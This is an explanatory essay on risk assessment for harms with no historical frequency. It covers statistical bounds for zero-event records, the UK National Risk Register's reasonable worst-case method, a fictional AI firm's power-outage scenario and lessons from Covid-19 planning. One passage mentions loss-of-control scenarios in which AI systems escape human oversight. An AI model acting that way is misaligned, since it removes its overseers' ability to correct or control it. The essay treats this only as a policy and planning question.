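# Assessing unprecedented harms without frequency estimates: capability thresholds, reasonable worst cases and conditional scenarios

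## Why some harms have no usable frequency

Risk assessment means working out what could go wrong for an organisation or a country, how likely each thing is, and how much damage it would do. For most of the harms that worry them, insurers, hospitals, airlines and governments can start from a count of past events. A motor insurer, for example, knows how many of its drivers crashed last year. They can use such counts to estimate how often an event happens, which is called a *frequency estimate*.

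A harm that has never happened leaves no past cases from which to estimate a frequency. In *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) give the example of someone using an AI system to create a bioweapon, and they observe that many of the most consequential events are also unprecedented. Organisations still have to decide how much to spend on preventing such events and which to deal with first. Without a frequency, some tie their safeguards to what an AI system can do, some plan for a reasonable worst case, and some assume the event has happened and study what follows.

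### Registers, matrices and bands

A *risk register* is a table with one row for each risk. The template in *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management* (2025), from the US standards institute NIST, gives each row a description of the scenario, a likelihood, an impact, an "exposure rating" that combines likelihood with impact, a planned response and its cost, a named owner and a status. Managers rank the rows by exposure and direct attention and money to the top of the list. A row without a likelihood therefore has no exposure rating, no expected loss (probability multiplied by the loss) and no place in the ranking.

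To see all the rows at once, many organisations plot them on a *likelihood-impact matrix*, a grid with impact along one side and likelihood along the other. A rare catastrophe sits in one corner and a frequent nuisance in the opposite corner. The likelihood side is usually divided into a handful of *likelihood bands*, ranges of probability into which an assessor places each risk. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) has five bands, running from below 0.2% to above 25%. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* defines the percentage as the chance that the scenario happens at least once in the assessment period. An assessor who could never defend an exact figure such as "2.3%" may be able to defend a band such as "1 to 5%".

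An assessor can choose a probability band using a frequency estimate or a *judged probability*, which is based on expert judgement or a model rather than a record of such events. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) contains many judged probabilities. Its 272 experts put the probability of catastrophic harm within five years at 10% or more in 18 of 24 areas of AI risk, where catastrophic means roughly a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. These estimates may be good, but they are carefully gathered opinions. Once an assessor enters "5 to 25%" in a table, a reader cannot tell whether it came from a century of flood records or an afternoon's discussion.

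### A row with no events behind it

Ostler is a fictional company that sells access to a large AI model. One row of its risk register reads, "our model helps a group cause a national power outage." This has never happened to Ostler or to any real company.

Parts of this scenario have happened. Spain and Portugal suffered major power outages in 2025 after a cascading voltage surge. In August 2026, *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* (Sabin, 2026) reported that US officials had warned of hackers using an AI-generated script against a device common in critical infrastructure, during a series of attacks on American water systems. It also cites a report in The Telegraph that Iran-backed hackers had broken into a British power plant, prompting a four-day shutdown that did not affect the country's wider supply.

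These near misses are good reason for Ostler to keep the row, but they are not enough to estimate a frequency for it. Estimating how often national outages would happen from the number of plant shutdowns requires knowing what share of shutdowns spread to the whole grid when attackers have AI help, and nobody has a record of that either.

Ostler has at least identified this event. *Dark Speculation* (2025), a paper on estimating catastrophic harm from the most capable AI models, argues that many of the risks are unanticipated as well as unobserved, so analysts cannot even list the events that would need probabilities. Everything below concerns the easier case, where the event has been listed and only its likelihood is missing.

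### What ten clean years prove

Suppose Ostler has ten years of records without such an outage, which is a long time for so young an industry. The quickest way to fill the cell is to divide zero events by ten years and write 0%. Gasiola and colleagues note that a frequentist, who takes probability to mean observed frequency, may do this. They also point out that if no recorded events means zero probability and therefore zero risk, a company can lower its official risk by collecting less data.

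A better use of the record is to ask how high the true probability could be before ten clean years became surprising. Let p be the probability of the event in any one year. The chance of a clean year is 1 − p. If the years are independent and p stays the same, the chance of n clean years in a row is (1 − p)^n. Now find the p at which a record this clean would turn up only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

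Any larger p would make a record with no events even less likely, so statisticians call this value the 95% upper bound. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, 1995) presented the formula to surgeons, along with the statistician Hanley's shortcut that the bound is close to 3/n once n is above about 30. The paper applied the method to well-known published series of keyhole surgery in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injury to a major blood vessel. Depending on the series, those records were compatible with a true rate of up to 4 in 1,000 or up to 12 in 100.

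For Ostler, n is 10. The tenth root of 0.05 is 0.741, so the bound is 26% a year. At that rate, the chance of no outage in five years is 0.741⁵, or 0.22, which leaves a 78% chance of at least one. A decade without an event is therefore compatible with every likelihood band from "below 0.2%" to "above 25%".

The table uses the same formula in reverse to show how long a record would be needed to close these gaps, for a five-year assessment period and for the two-year period that the UK government applies to malicious risks.

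| To rule out a probability above | Clean years needed, five-year period | Clean years needed, two-year period |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | about 52 | about 21 |
| 5% | about 290 | about 120 |
| 1% | about 1,500 | about 600 |
| 0.2% | about 7,500 | about 3,000 |

Ostler would need more than 5,000 years without such an outage before its record alone could justify placing the outage in the lowest likelihood band for a five-year period.

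Counting conversations instead of years would not change Ostler's bound on the annual risk. If its model handles a billion conversations a year, the company has ten billion clean conversations, and the bound per conversation is 3 in 10 billion. But the register uses annual probabilities. Over a billion conversations, that bound gives exactly the same 26% as before, because the algebra is the same. Gasiola and colleagues warn that "this interaction causes harm" will nearly always look improbable, while "some interaction causes harm this year" may not, and that a company can pick whichever unit makes it look safer.

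Pooling helps a little. Ten companies with ten years each without an incident have a hundred company-years between them, which lowers the bound for any one company to 3% a year, or 14% over five years. That rules out the top band but not the other four. Pooling also assumes that the ten companies run the same risk.

The 26% is the highest probability that Ostler's record doesn't rule out, not an estimate Ostler should believe. It depends heavily on the length of the record: a company with three clean years would get 63%, though a shorter record doesn't in itself make its model more dangerous. Entering the bound "to be safe" can also backfire. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) describes the case of one author's newborn daughter, the first baby to test positive in a screening programme for rare disorders after about 13,000 correct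 negatives. Using the cautious upper bound for the test's false-positive rate gave her a 1.8% chance of having the disorder, while using the best estimate gave 5.3%, so caution about the test made her risk look smaller. In Ostler's register, entering the upper bound would rank the outage above almost everything else and divert money from risks estimated from actual counts.

Winkler and his co-authors prefer a Bayesian calculation, which starts from a prior (a spread of belief about the probability before seeing the data) and updates it on the record. When the record contains no events, the result depends heavily on the choice of prior, which would hardly matter if there were plenty. For ten trials with no events, priors that statisticians commonly regard as neutral put the 95% upper limit anywhere from almost zero to 23.8%.

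An informative prior does much better, as Winkler and colleagues show with the example of a new contrast agent for X-rays. None of the first 167 patients had a serious reaction, so the 3/n shortcut gives an upper bound of 1.8%. But doctors knew that the old agent caused such reactions in 0.15% of patients. Starting from that figure, Winkler and colleagues arrived at a best estimate of 0.022% for the new agent, which relied mostly on the old agent's long record. Ostler has no comparable record, so any prior it chose would be somebody's judgement, and the resulting probability would reflect that judgement far more than data.

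### A moving process and an opponent who learns

So far we have assumed, in Ostler's favour, that p stays the same from year to year. That is hard to believe for an AI company, because by the tenth year it will have a different model, and the model's users, their tools and the grid's defences will have changed too.

AI models can differ greatly in capability. Sabin (2026), in *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems*, describes tests in which the security firm Frenos asked ten AI models to plan attacks on industrial systems. Three succeeded in roughly 90% of attempts, while another succeeded in about 5%. Planning an attack in a test is much easier than blacking out a country, and Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, stress that a capability score is only an input to a risk estimate. Still, if Ostler spent nine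 years selling something like the weakest of those models and one year selling something like the strongest, its ten years without an incident are mostly evidence about a product it no longer sells. The pooled record of ten companies has the same flaw. Touzet and colleagues write that for new capabilities, historical data are lacking and methods that rely on long-run frequencies often do not apply.

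The other assumption was that the years are independent, which is doubtful when someone is trying to cause the event and can learn from failure. Touzet and colleagues give the example of phishing, the sending of fake messages to steal passwords. An attacker whose first hundred attempts fail uses those failures to design the next one. An analyst who treats the attempts as a hundred identical coin tosses will conclude that the defence is solid and underestimate the chance of an eventual breach. A group may have been learning during some of Ostler's clean years.

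Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, made a broader version of this argument long before the present AI systems. Engineers developed probabilistic risk assessment for equipment such as pumps and valves, which does not adapt to inspections, whereas terrorists research their options before choosing one. This is a problem for judged probabilities as well as for frequencies. Brown and Cox point out that an estimate of where an adversary will strike can be self-defeating, and do worse than a random guess, if the adversary uses it. If Ostler concludes that nobody will attempt the outage by a certain route, and so guards that route lightly, the route becomes more attractive to anyone who finds out.

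So the 7,500 years in the table are a best case. They would be enough if the model never changed and its opponents never learned, but neither is true for Ostler.

### Three ways to do without

A *capability threshold* is a specified ability that calls for stronger safeguards once an AI system has it. Ostler would test whether its model can plan a workable attack on a grid. If it can, Ostler would tighten access to the model without first estimating how often anyone would attempt such an attack.

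A *reasonable worst-case scenario* is the worst plausible version of a risk after planners have excluded the highly unlikely versions. The UK's national risk register is based on these scenarios. Ostler would describe the extent and duration of one such outage and scale its preparations to match.

In *conditional scenario analysis*, the analyst assumes that the event has happened and works out what follows, without estimating how likely it is. Ostler would start from the outage and trace what fails next, who gets hurt, and what the company would have to do in the first few hours.

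Each of these methods lets Ostler act while the likelihood cell stays empty, but each may still depend on a judgement about likelihood. Somebody had to decide that planning an attack on a grid was an ability worth testing for, that certain outages were too unlikely to plan for, and that this event was the one to analyse. A view about what is likely could have influenced any of those decisions, and if nobody wrote it down, nobody can check it or argue with it. We therefore need to establish whether each method removes the judgement about likelihood or only makes it less visible.

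## Writing a reasonable worst-case scenario the UK way

The UK government keeps a classified list of the gravest dangers to the country, the National Security Risk Assessment, and publishes a version for emergency planners and businesses. The latest public version, the *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), came out on 14 July and has 87 standalone risks and eight linked scenarios. Some, such as river flooding, have decades of records, while others, such as the loss of Britain's whole electricity grid at once, have never happened. Officials describe all of them as reasonable worst-case scenarios and plot nearly all of them on one likelihood-impact matrix.

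The common form makes the risks comparable. According to guidance for departments, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) published as evidence, it stops officials from comparing the best case of one risk with the worst case of another. The scenario is meant for planning, not as a forecast.

### From a department to the matrix

Every risk has an owner, the government department that deals with the subject day to day. The owner consults scientists, industry and the intelligence agencies, then describes the scenario in enough detail for someone to score it. Older guidance from around 2016, published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, gives "Flooding of up to 360,000 properties for up to 14 days" as a model outcome. It says a scenario should be narrower than "terrorism", which is too broad to plan for, but broader than one type of explosive at one site.

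The owner sets aside versions of the event beyond the *plausibility cut-off*, the point at which the owner considers them highly unlikely. The worst remaining version becomes the scenario.

The owner then scores the damage from 0 to 5 on each of seven dimensions: human welfare, public behaviour, essential services, the economy, the environment, security and international relations. Officials combine these scores into one impact score from 1 to 5, giving the most weight to the most severe consequences.

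The next step is to assign a likelihood band. The assessment period is five years for accidents and natural hazards but two for malicious acts because, according to the UK government's guide to the register, malicious threats can change much more quickly. The table shows the likelihood scale beside two of the impact scales from the UK government's *National Risk Register 2025 edition* (2025). Each risk has one likelihood score and one impact score.

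| Score | Likelihood in the period | Deaths | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | below 0.2% | 1–8 | millions of pounds |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 9–40 | tens of millions |
| 3 | 1–5% | 41–200 | hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5–25% | 201–1,000 | billions |
| 5 | above 25% | more than 1,000 | tens of billions |

Each step up the likelihood scale multiplies the probability by about five, and each step up the deaths scale does the same for the number of deaths. Moving up one step on one scale and down one on the other therefore leaves expected deaths roughly unchanged, which makes the matrix a crude chart of expected loss. This stops working at the top of the impact scale, where a disaster that kills 1,100 people gets the same score for deaths as one that kills a million.

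The two assessment periods also distort the comparison a little. A 5% chance over five years is about 1% a year, while a 5% chance over two years is about 2.5% a year. Officials therefore expect a cyber attack, assessed over two years, about 2.5 times as often as a flood given the same percentage over five years.

Finally, panels of experts from outside the department challenge the draft. Each panel has an independent chair, according to *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan*, a Cabinet Office (2026) progress report. The panels look for missing evidence, uncertain figures and inconsistent scores. Under the 2016 guidance, the department could reject a recommendation but had to give its reasons. Officials give each score a confidence rating and, on each risk's own page, show the uncertainty as lines extending from the risk's dot. The summary matrix, which most people will look at, leaves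 those lines out.

### How officials score an attack

The department estimates the likelihood of a flood or a rail accident from data, modelling and expert analysis. For an attack, assessors judge whether anyone wants to carry it out (intent), whether they could (capability), and whether the attack would succeed against the target's defences (vulnerability). Under the 2016 guidance, the Joint Terrorism Analysis Centre agreed the intent and capability scores for terrorism, the Centre for Cyber Assessments agreed those for cyber attacks, and the agency responsible for protecting national infrastructure usually agreed the vulnerability scores.

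This division is useful when an attack has never happened, because there may still be evidence about each part. An intercepted message can reveal intent, a laboratory test can reveal capability, and an engineer can inspect the defences. Turning the three findings into a percentage is much harder, because it requires knowing how often such a combination ends in a successful attack, and nobody has a record of that. The Cabinet Office says assessors balance intent against the other two to reach one percentage, but its account of the method contains no formula.

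In 2016 officials gave natural hazards and accidents a "likelihood" in percentages, and rated the "plausibility" of attacks on a separate scale. They have since put all these risks on one percentage axis. A minister can now compare the likelihood of a cyber attack with that of a flood, but the shared axis doesn't show the difference in evidence behind the two numbers.

The percentages for attacks come from a yardstick that British intelligence analysts use to match verbal phrases to probability ranges. "Highly unlikely" means 5–25%, and "remote chance" means 0–5%. The register has three bands within "remote chance", so an analyst who reports a remote chance of an attack on the grid has not specified whether it belongs in the 1–5% band or the band below 0.2%, where the probability could be more than twenty times lower.

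### Where likelihood comes in

Officials first consider likelihood when deciding whether a risk deserves an entry, before anyone drafts a scenario. The guidance that the Inquiry published in 2024 required either evidence of at least a 1 in 100,000 chance in the next year, or credible evidence that potential attackers had the intent and capability and that the country was vulnerable. That guidance is undated, and the present rule may differ. The 2016 guidance set the threshold at a 1 in 20,000 chance over five years, which is about the same annual chance.

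By the formula applied to Ostler's ten clean years, it would take about 300,000 years without an event to show from the record alone that a risk falls below that threshold. The later guidance also misprints the threshold as 0.00001% (1 in 10 million) instead of 0.001%. Perhaps few of its users had to calculate with the number.

The alternative test helps with unprecedented attacks because intent and capability can qualify a risk for the list without a percentage estimate, but it doesn't cover unprecedented accidents. The guidance also gives lack of evidence as a reason to leave a risk out and keep it under review, so a department could exclude an accident involving a new technology largely because the technology is new.

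Likelihood matters again at the plausibility cut-off, because somebody has to decide which versions are highly unlikely. The official definition gives no number, and the intelligence yardstick's range of 5–25% would not work here. Officials would have to discard scenarios that they have placed in that band, including the pandemic. The guide to the 2026 register even describes a total failure of the grid as "highly unlikely", although it is one of the register's most prominent entries.

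In practice, then, each department decides for itself how unlikely an event it will plan for. One department might plan for an event it expects once in a thousand years, and another for nothing rarer than once in a hundred. Both would call the result a reasonable worst case, but the first would be much more pessimistic.

The last place where judgement enters is the likelihood band, where it is at least visible. The band depends on the cut-off, because the assessor is estimating the likelihood of a scenario that somebody has already chosen. In the UK government's *Health Security Risk Assessment (HSRA) 2025 edition* (2025), staff draft the scenario, then assess how likely it is over five years. A milder scenario would get a higher likelihood than a harsher one, so anyone who challenges the band without asking about the cut-off is checking only part of the decision.

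### One scenario in place of a range

What the method does replace is the full range of severities. A complete description of a risk would give, for every level of severity s, the probability G(s) of at least one event that bad or worse during the period. G falls as s rises: small floods are common and enormous ones are rare. A reasonable worst-case scenario picks one severity, s*, and the likelihood band is a rough statement of G(s*). (The published method doesn't specify whether worse versions count towards the band, but "this bad or worse" is the natural reading, since no event ever matches a scenario exactly.)

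Two risks can share that one point, and so look identical on the matrix, but differ enormously in their more severe outcomes. Suppose each has a 1% chance of killing at least 1,000 people. The first can't kill more than 2,000, so such events add at most 20 to the expected number of deaths. The second has a 0.1% chance of killing 100,000, which alone adds 100 expected deaths.

The method can cover some of what a single scenario leaves out. The 2016 guidance called for short descriptions of a milder, more likely version and a harsher, less likely one. The current register can include separate scenarios where the effects or the planning would differ substantially, as it does for coastal, river and surface-water flooding. The Covid-19 Inquiry nevertheless criticised the reliance on a single scenario, and the government is now reviewing whether to consider several.

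### A new disease and a solar storm

"Disease X" is the World Health Organization's name for a future pandemic caused by a pathogen nobody has yet identified. In the 2026 register's scenario, half the UK population falls ill. Officials rate its impact as catastrophic and its likelihood as 5–25% over five years, but acknowledge that the share of people who fall ill could be higher or lower.

Analysts can count past pandemics, though not past outbreaks of an unknown pathogen. The world has had five well-known respiratory pandemics since 1918, beginning in 1918, 1957, 1968, 2009 and 2020. At that rate, the chance of at least one in five years is about 21%. Not all of them would be as severe as the scenario; the 2009 swine flu was far less severe. The official band is wide enough to fit anything from a quarter of pandemics being that severe to all of them. The register therefore uses a single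 band to combine a frequency-based estimate of the chance of a pandemic with a judgement about how likely a pandemic is to be that severe.

Scientists who study solar storms have made the choice of a worst case easier to inspect. Eruptions on the Sun can disturb power grids, satellites and aircraft. In *Development of Space Weather Reasonable Worst-Case Scenarios for the UK National Risk Assessment* (2021), Mike Hapgood and colleagues set out scenarios first prepared at the request of government officials, after a volcanic eruption in Iceland in 2010 prompted a review of natural hazards. They described separately each kind of disturbance that could damage a particular kind of infrastructure, rather than combining them into one story. For example, a fast-changing magnetic field threatens the grid, while radiation threatens satellites. They aimed for conditions that occur roughly once in a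 century. Many of the instruments have run for only a few decades, so they had to extrapolate from smaller storms and draw on historical ones such as the great storm of 1859.

Critics can dispute a stated cut-off of this kind. Someone who thinks once a century is too lenient can ask for once in two centuries and see how the scenario changes. Small revisions can also matter. A storm with a 1% chance each year has a 4.9% chance over five years, just under the boundary between the 1–5% and 5–25% bands, so a slightly higher estimate would move it into the higher band.

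Extrapolation is possible here because small solar storms are common and involve much the same physics as large ones. Ostler has no small AI-assisted national outages to extrapolate from.

### Ostler drafts its scenario

Ostler's register already has the row "our model helps a group cause a national power outage", which the company now has to turn into a scenario. Assuming the outage happens in Britain, the company can start from a scenario in the 2023 national register. As quoted by the trade magazine Professional Security, it describes a cyber attack that shuts down power nationally, with supplies taking up to seven days to return.

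Ostler first has to define "helps". If asking the model to translate an email counts, nearly any attack will qualify. Ostler counts an attack only if the group used the model to find the weakness and write the attack code, and could not have done both in time without it. This makes the event rarer and easier to connect to safeguards that Ostler controls.

Then Ostler lists versions of the outage and decides what to do with each.

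| Version | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| One town loses power for six hours | Set aside | Too mild; the ordinary incident plan covers it |
| One region loses power for two days | Keep as the milder version | Likelier than a national outage, and calls for a similar first response |
| The whole grid fails and supplies return over seven days | **Choose** | An official scenario exists, and attackers have already reached parts of the energy system |
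| The whole grid fails and attackers wreck large transformers, leaving some areas without power for months | Set aside | Needs physical damage at many sites at once, which Ostler judges far less likely |
| The whole grid fails three times in one winter | Set aside | Ostler expects emergency defences after the first attack |

The last two decisions set the plausibility cut-off. Both are judgements about likelihood that Ostler has to make without data. A grid engineer might object, for instance, that spare transformers are so scarce that damage at only a few sites would cause months of disruption. Ostler would then have to consider the fourth version again.

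Ostler follows the UK method and scores the impact by the harm to the country. A company cannot lose much more than it is worth, so counting only Ostler's own losses would badly understate the harm. The UK economy produces roughly £3 trillion a year, or £8 billion a day. If half of that stopped for a week, the loss would be nearly £30 billion, which scores 5. Essential services would also score 5, because water, sewage, fuel distribution and communications fail soon after the power does. Ostler doesn't know whether deaths would run to hundreds or thousands, but the overall score is 5 either way.

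The likelihood is much harder. This is a malicious act, so the period is two years. Ostler breaks the event into steps and multiplies, which is its own device and not the official formula. It puts the chance that a capable group attempts such an attack with its model at 20%, the chance that the group gets into the grid's control systems at 5%, and the chance that the failure then spreads nationwide at 10%:

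0.20 × 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.001, or 0.1%.

That result belongs in the lowest band. A colleague who is slightly more worried about each step chooses 40%, 15% and 25%, which multiply to 1.5%, two bands higher. Both sets of numbers are plausible, and an intelligence analyst would describe both results as a remote chance.

Published scores for related risks can at least help identify an implausible estimate. Muncaster (2026) reported in *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* that officials put the likelihood of a cyber attack on water infrastructure at 5–25%, with a moderate impact and up to 200 deaths. Ostler's event is much more severe and also requires the attackers to depend on one company's model, so it should be less likely. This comparison rules out the top of the scale but doesn't help choose among the bottom three bands.

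Ostler enters 0.2–1%, marks its confidence as low, and draws the uncertainty line across all three bands. Even the lower of its two estimates, 0.1% over two years, is about 1 in 2,000 a year, some fifty times the threshold for the old inclusion test. The row stays, with a severe and fairly detailed scenario that the company can prepare for, although the scenario's position on the likelihood axis is still close to a guess.

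### Where AI sits in the UK system

No official entry would look quite like Ostler's, because the UK government treats AI mainly as a *chronic risk*, a long-term challenge that gradually wears away the economy, security or way of life. An *acute risk* is a distinct event that calls for an emergency response. The government's *Chronic Risks Analysis*, published in July 2025, covers 26 chronic risks, including the effects of AI's use and growing capability.

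Its method uses no likelihood bands or plausibility cut-off. The government explains that the usual probabilistic assessment is less effective for risks this enduring and entangled. Analysts instead gather evidence on the current position, hold workshops on possible futures, and map how one risk could trigger another. The government advises organisations to combine several chronic risks into short scenarios and follow the consequences for as long as twenty years or more. One of its examples combines AI-designed ransomware with a shortage of security staff, which leaves many firms unable to defend themselves. Participants should reject nothing as too improbable in the opening discussion, whereas a department drafting a reasonable worst case has to exclude scenarios that are too improbable.

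AI also enters the main register as something that makes other risks worse. At each update, departments must give evidence of how chronic risks such as AI affect the acute events they own. In the official system, Ostler's model would therefore count as one influence on the likelihood of a cyber attack on the electricity network, probably through the attackers' capability. That is sensible, but the likelihood score could fail to reflect a large effect, because the top of each middle band is five times the bottom. If AI quadrupled the chance of an attack from 1.1% to 4.4%, the score would still be 3.

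Some AI risks don't fit well under another entry in the register. In February 2026 an MP asked whether the next register would include loss-of-control scenarios, in which AI systems escape human oversight. The minister's written answer, *Artificial Intelligence* (Jarvis, 2026), did not commit to this. He said that the 2025 register already referred to AI as a chronic risk, and that the science department's separate AI risk register included loss of control.

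The July 2026 edition kept that position. The Cabinet Office's list of subjects new to the edition includes digital failure, disruption to data infrastructure, interference in democracy and cyber attacks on critical infrastructure, but not a standalone AI risk. The accompanying guide still classes the evolving impact of AI as chronic.

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, objected to this arrangement in 2023 because the acute risks did not include AI, even though AI could worsen accidents, cyber attacks and disinformation. The current requirement to consider AI within other risks addresses much of that objection. It does less to address loss of control, which could be a sudden event with no human attacker. The "chronic" label fits such an event less well than it fits a slow loss of jobs or public trust.

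However, moving loss of control into the main register would bring back the problem of inclusion. Officials would presumably assess an unintended loss of control as an accident, so they could not list it on the basis of an attacker's intent and capability. Under the older guidance, the risk's owner would need evidence of at least a 1 in 100,000 chance a year, or the risk could remain under review.

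Outside the register, the government has begun to prepare for sudden AI incidents. *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (Cabinet Office, 2026), published in October, announced work on how to respond to serious incidents involving AI agents, systems that carry out complex tasks with little supervision. The government expects that such an incident could move faster and spread wider than the emergencies governments are designed to handle. It will also look at how to identify and report near misses, which could eventually provide some of the evidence a register entry would need.

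## How a single scenario failed UK pandemic planning

The UK's reasonable worst-case method faced its hardest test when Covid-19 arrived in 2020. By the end of 2023, the UK had recorded more than 235,000 deaths involving the disease, according to Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry calls for 'fundamental reform' to civil emergency planning*. Baroness Hallett, the former judge who chairs the public inquiry, concluded in *Module 1 report* (2024) that the UK had "prepared for the wrong pandemic", although in 2019 many people in Britain and abroad had thought it was among the best prepared countries in the world. This is the best-documented failure of the method because her inquiry could compel officials to hand over documents and give evidence.

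### Two diseases with nothing between them

The national risk assessments of 2014, 2016 and 2019 had only two scenarios for infectious disease in humans. One was pandemic influenza, which officials had ranked as the country's most significant civil emergency risk since 2005. The other was an emerging infectious disease other than influenza, which officials modelled on SARS, a coronavirus disease that broke out in 2002 and 2003. In the table, "casualties" means people harmed but not killed, which is how Hallett uses the word.

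| Assessment | Influenza: deaths | Influenza: casualties | Emerging disease: deaths | Emerging disease: casualties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 750,000 | half the population | 200 | 2,000 |
| 2016 | 750,000 | 30 million | 101–1,000 | 2,000–10,000 |
| 2019 | 820,000 | 32.8 million | 200 | 2,000 |

In the UK's 2019 risk assessment, the pandemic influenza scenario had about 4,000 times as many deaths as the scenario for emerging infectious diseases. Covid-19 fell between the two, and no national plan covered a coronavirus that spread through the whole population. Officials had assumed that the influenza scenario would adequately represent every pandemic.

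In February 2013, the Advisory Committee on Dangerous Pathogens told the health department that an emerging disease was "likely" and "probable", but that it could suggest no further estimate of likelihood or impact. The department then based its scenario solely on SARS, which Hallett calls a significant error. The scenario was small because the department, without an estimate of how large an outbreak might be, used the size of one for which it had data. Ostler would make the same mistake if it scored a national power outage by the damage from one power plant's four-day shutdown.

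The UK may have had no national plan even for the SARS-sized scenario. Between 2008 and 2019, the risk assessments repeatedly stated that the health department had a contingency plan for SARS. The Inquiry asked for this plan, but the government never produced one. The Inquiry did receive an interim SARS plan from 2003, which the Health Protection Agency had written for its own response. It also received a 2014 plan for MERS, another coronavirus disease, but Public Health England had marked that plan as internal. Hallett was not satisfied that a UK-wide plan had ever existed.

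SARS and MERS had already shown what coronaviruses could do, so Hallett rejected the claim by several witnesses and departments that Covid-19 was a "black swan", an event too far outside experience for anyone to have foreseen. She accepted that influenza deserved a scenario and remains the greatest pandemic risk, but she objected that planners made it their only pandemic scenario.

Hallett wanted a scenario in which some new pathogen, other than influenza, reached pandemic scale. Officials could have written one in 2014 without having to predict the virus that emerged in 2019, although the omission is easy to identify in hindsight.

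### Where the 3% came from

Matt Hancock became health secretary in July 2018. In a note included in his first briefing, Clara Swinson, a senior official in his department, called pandemic influenza the government's highest risk. She put the annual likelihood of a pandemic at 3%, "based on 3 pandemics in the 20th century", and deaths in the reasonable worst case at 750,000.

The 3% is a rough frequency estimate, calculated by dividing three events by a hundred years. If pandemics arrive independently and at a steady rate, a count of three in a century is compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a true rate anywhere from about 0.6% to 9% a year. The chance of a pandemic within five years would then be between 3% and roughly 36%, a range spanning three of the register's likelihood bands.

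A busy minister could also easily misread it. Swinson's note put the 3% and the 750,000 deaths in the same sentence, but the 3% is the chance of a pandemic of any severity, while the 750,000 deaths are for the worst plausible one. The chance of a pandemic that deadly must therefore be lower than 3%.

The more consequential problem was that all three pandemics were influenza, so dividing their number by a hundred years gives no information about how often a different kind of virus might cause a pandemic. Officials could use influenza's record to estimate its likelihood and build a scenario on the scale of a national catastrophe, but they had no such record for a coronavirus pandemic and did neither.

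### Reading a scenario as a prediction

Dame Deirdre Hine, who reviewed the UK's response to the 2009 swine flu pandemic, recorded unease in 2010 about reasonable worst-case scenarios because people could mistake them for predictions.

Hallett shares this concern, and recommends several scenarios "up to and beyond the reasonable worst case". Planners who work from incompatible scenarios can hardly mistake all of them for forecasts. Including scenarios beyond the reasonable worst case is a bigger change than it looks, because planners would have to write down some of those they now discard as too implausible. Other people could then at least see where the plausibility cut-off lies.

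### Planning for the deaths instead of preventing them

The influenza scenario largely left out anything the government might do to slow the disease. The 2019 assessment explained that the effect of countermeasures was hard to predict because it would depend on the virus. Leaving them out is defensible as modelling, because estimating a countermeasure's benefit requires first estimating what would happen without it.

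Planners went wrong when they treated the result as a fixed amount of illness and death, and prepared to cope with it. Hancock told the Inquiry that this was a failure of "doctrine", and his predecessor Jeremy Hunt agreed. Sir Christopher Whitty, England's chief medical officer, "half" agreed. He thought officials had given too little thought to stopping a pandemic on the scale of Covid-19, but were right to want a practical plan for when everything else had failed.

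For the emerging-disease scenario, by contrast, officials in 2019 assumed that basic contact tracing (finding the people an infected person has met) would bring the outbreak under control. So the estimate of 200 deaths included the effect of countermeasures, while the estimate of 820,000 did not. This accounted for some of the difference between the figures, but readers might not have noticed, because the risk assessments did not always state which countermeasures officials had assumed. Nobody considered a disease that would reach pandemic scale and still require contact tracing as a first step.

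Every impact score depends on an assumption like this. Ostler's estimate of nearly £30 billion for a national outage is based on engineers restoring power within a week.

In October 2013 Sir Mark Walport, then the government's chief scientific adviser, wrote to the prime minister that departments used the national risk assessment fairly well to handle emergencies and clear up afterwards, but only "variably" to decide how to prevent them. He repeated the point to officials twice in 2014, and later told the Inquiry that he was beginning to sound like "a broken record". In March 2017 a board overseeing the next assessment agreed that supporting decisions about prevention was admirable, but felt that doing so should not make the document less agile.

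Officials who don't expect to stop a disease have little reason to build a testing and tracing system that can grow quickly, or to study the harm that stopping the disease might do. A cross-government board noted in April 2022 that lockdown partly accounted for a 25% fall in GDP between February and April 2020, and that the government's assessments still contained no full risk assessment for such measures.

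### More scenarios and less weight on likelihood

In January 2021 the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, the Cabinet Office unit that produced the risk assessments, commissioned the first external review of the method. The reviewers consulted more than 130 stakeholders and reported that September. The public version, the Royal Academy of Engineering's *Building resilience*, makes 13 recommendations. One is to write a range of scenarios for each risk. Another is to set priorities by impact and preparedness instead of mainly by likelihood, because nobody can assess likelihood with high confidence for every risk.

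The engineers had two main objections to relying on one scenario. Different versions of an event can call for different responses, as Covid-19 had just shown, and a single scenario can hide what they call cumulative risk. Suppose a new disease could take ten distinct forms, each with an independent 0.8% chance of appearing within five years. A register that describes only one form would put it in the 0.2–1% band. But the chance that at least one of the ten appears is 1 − 0.992¹⁰, or 7.7%, which belongs two bands higher. The register would therefore greatly understate the danger from new diseases, even though its entry is accurate for the form it describes.

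The Academy also identified assumptions that the method seemed to depend on, and was unsure whether anyone had explained them to the departments doing the work. One was that general capabilities built for the worst case would also deal with more probable, less severe versions. Covid-19 is a strong counterexample, because it killed far fewer people than the 820,000 in the influenza scenario but required large-scale testing and tracing, which the influenza plan had not prepared the country to do. Planners had thought of the alternatives to their scenario as milder, but the important one was a different kind of disease.

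Katharine Hammond, who ran the Civil Contingencies Secretariat from 2016 to 2020, defended the method to the Inquiry, arguing that nobody could reasonably plan for everything. Her unit used risk assessment to identify the capabilities the country needed, and relied on adapting them quickly when something unexpected happened. She said that writing several pandemic scenarios would have taken too many resources, and that the secretariat "did not realistically have the capacity".

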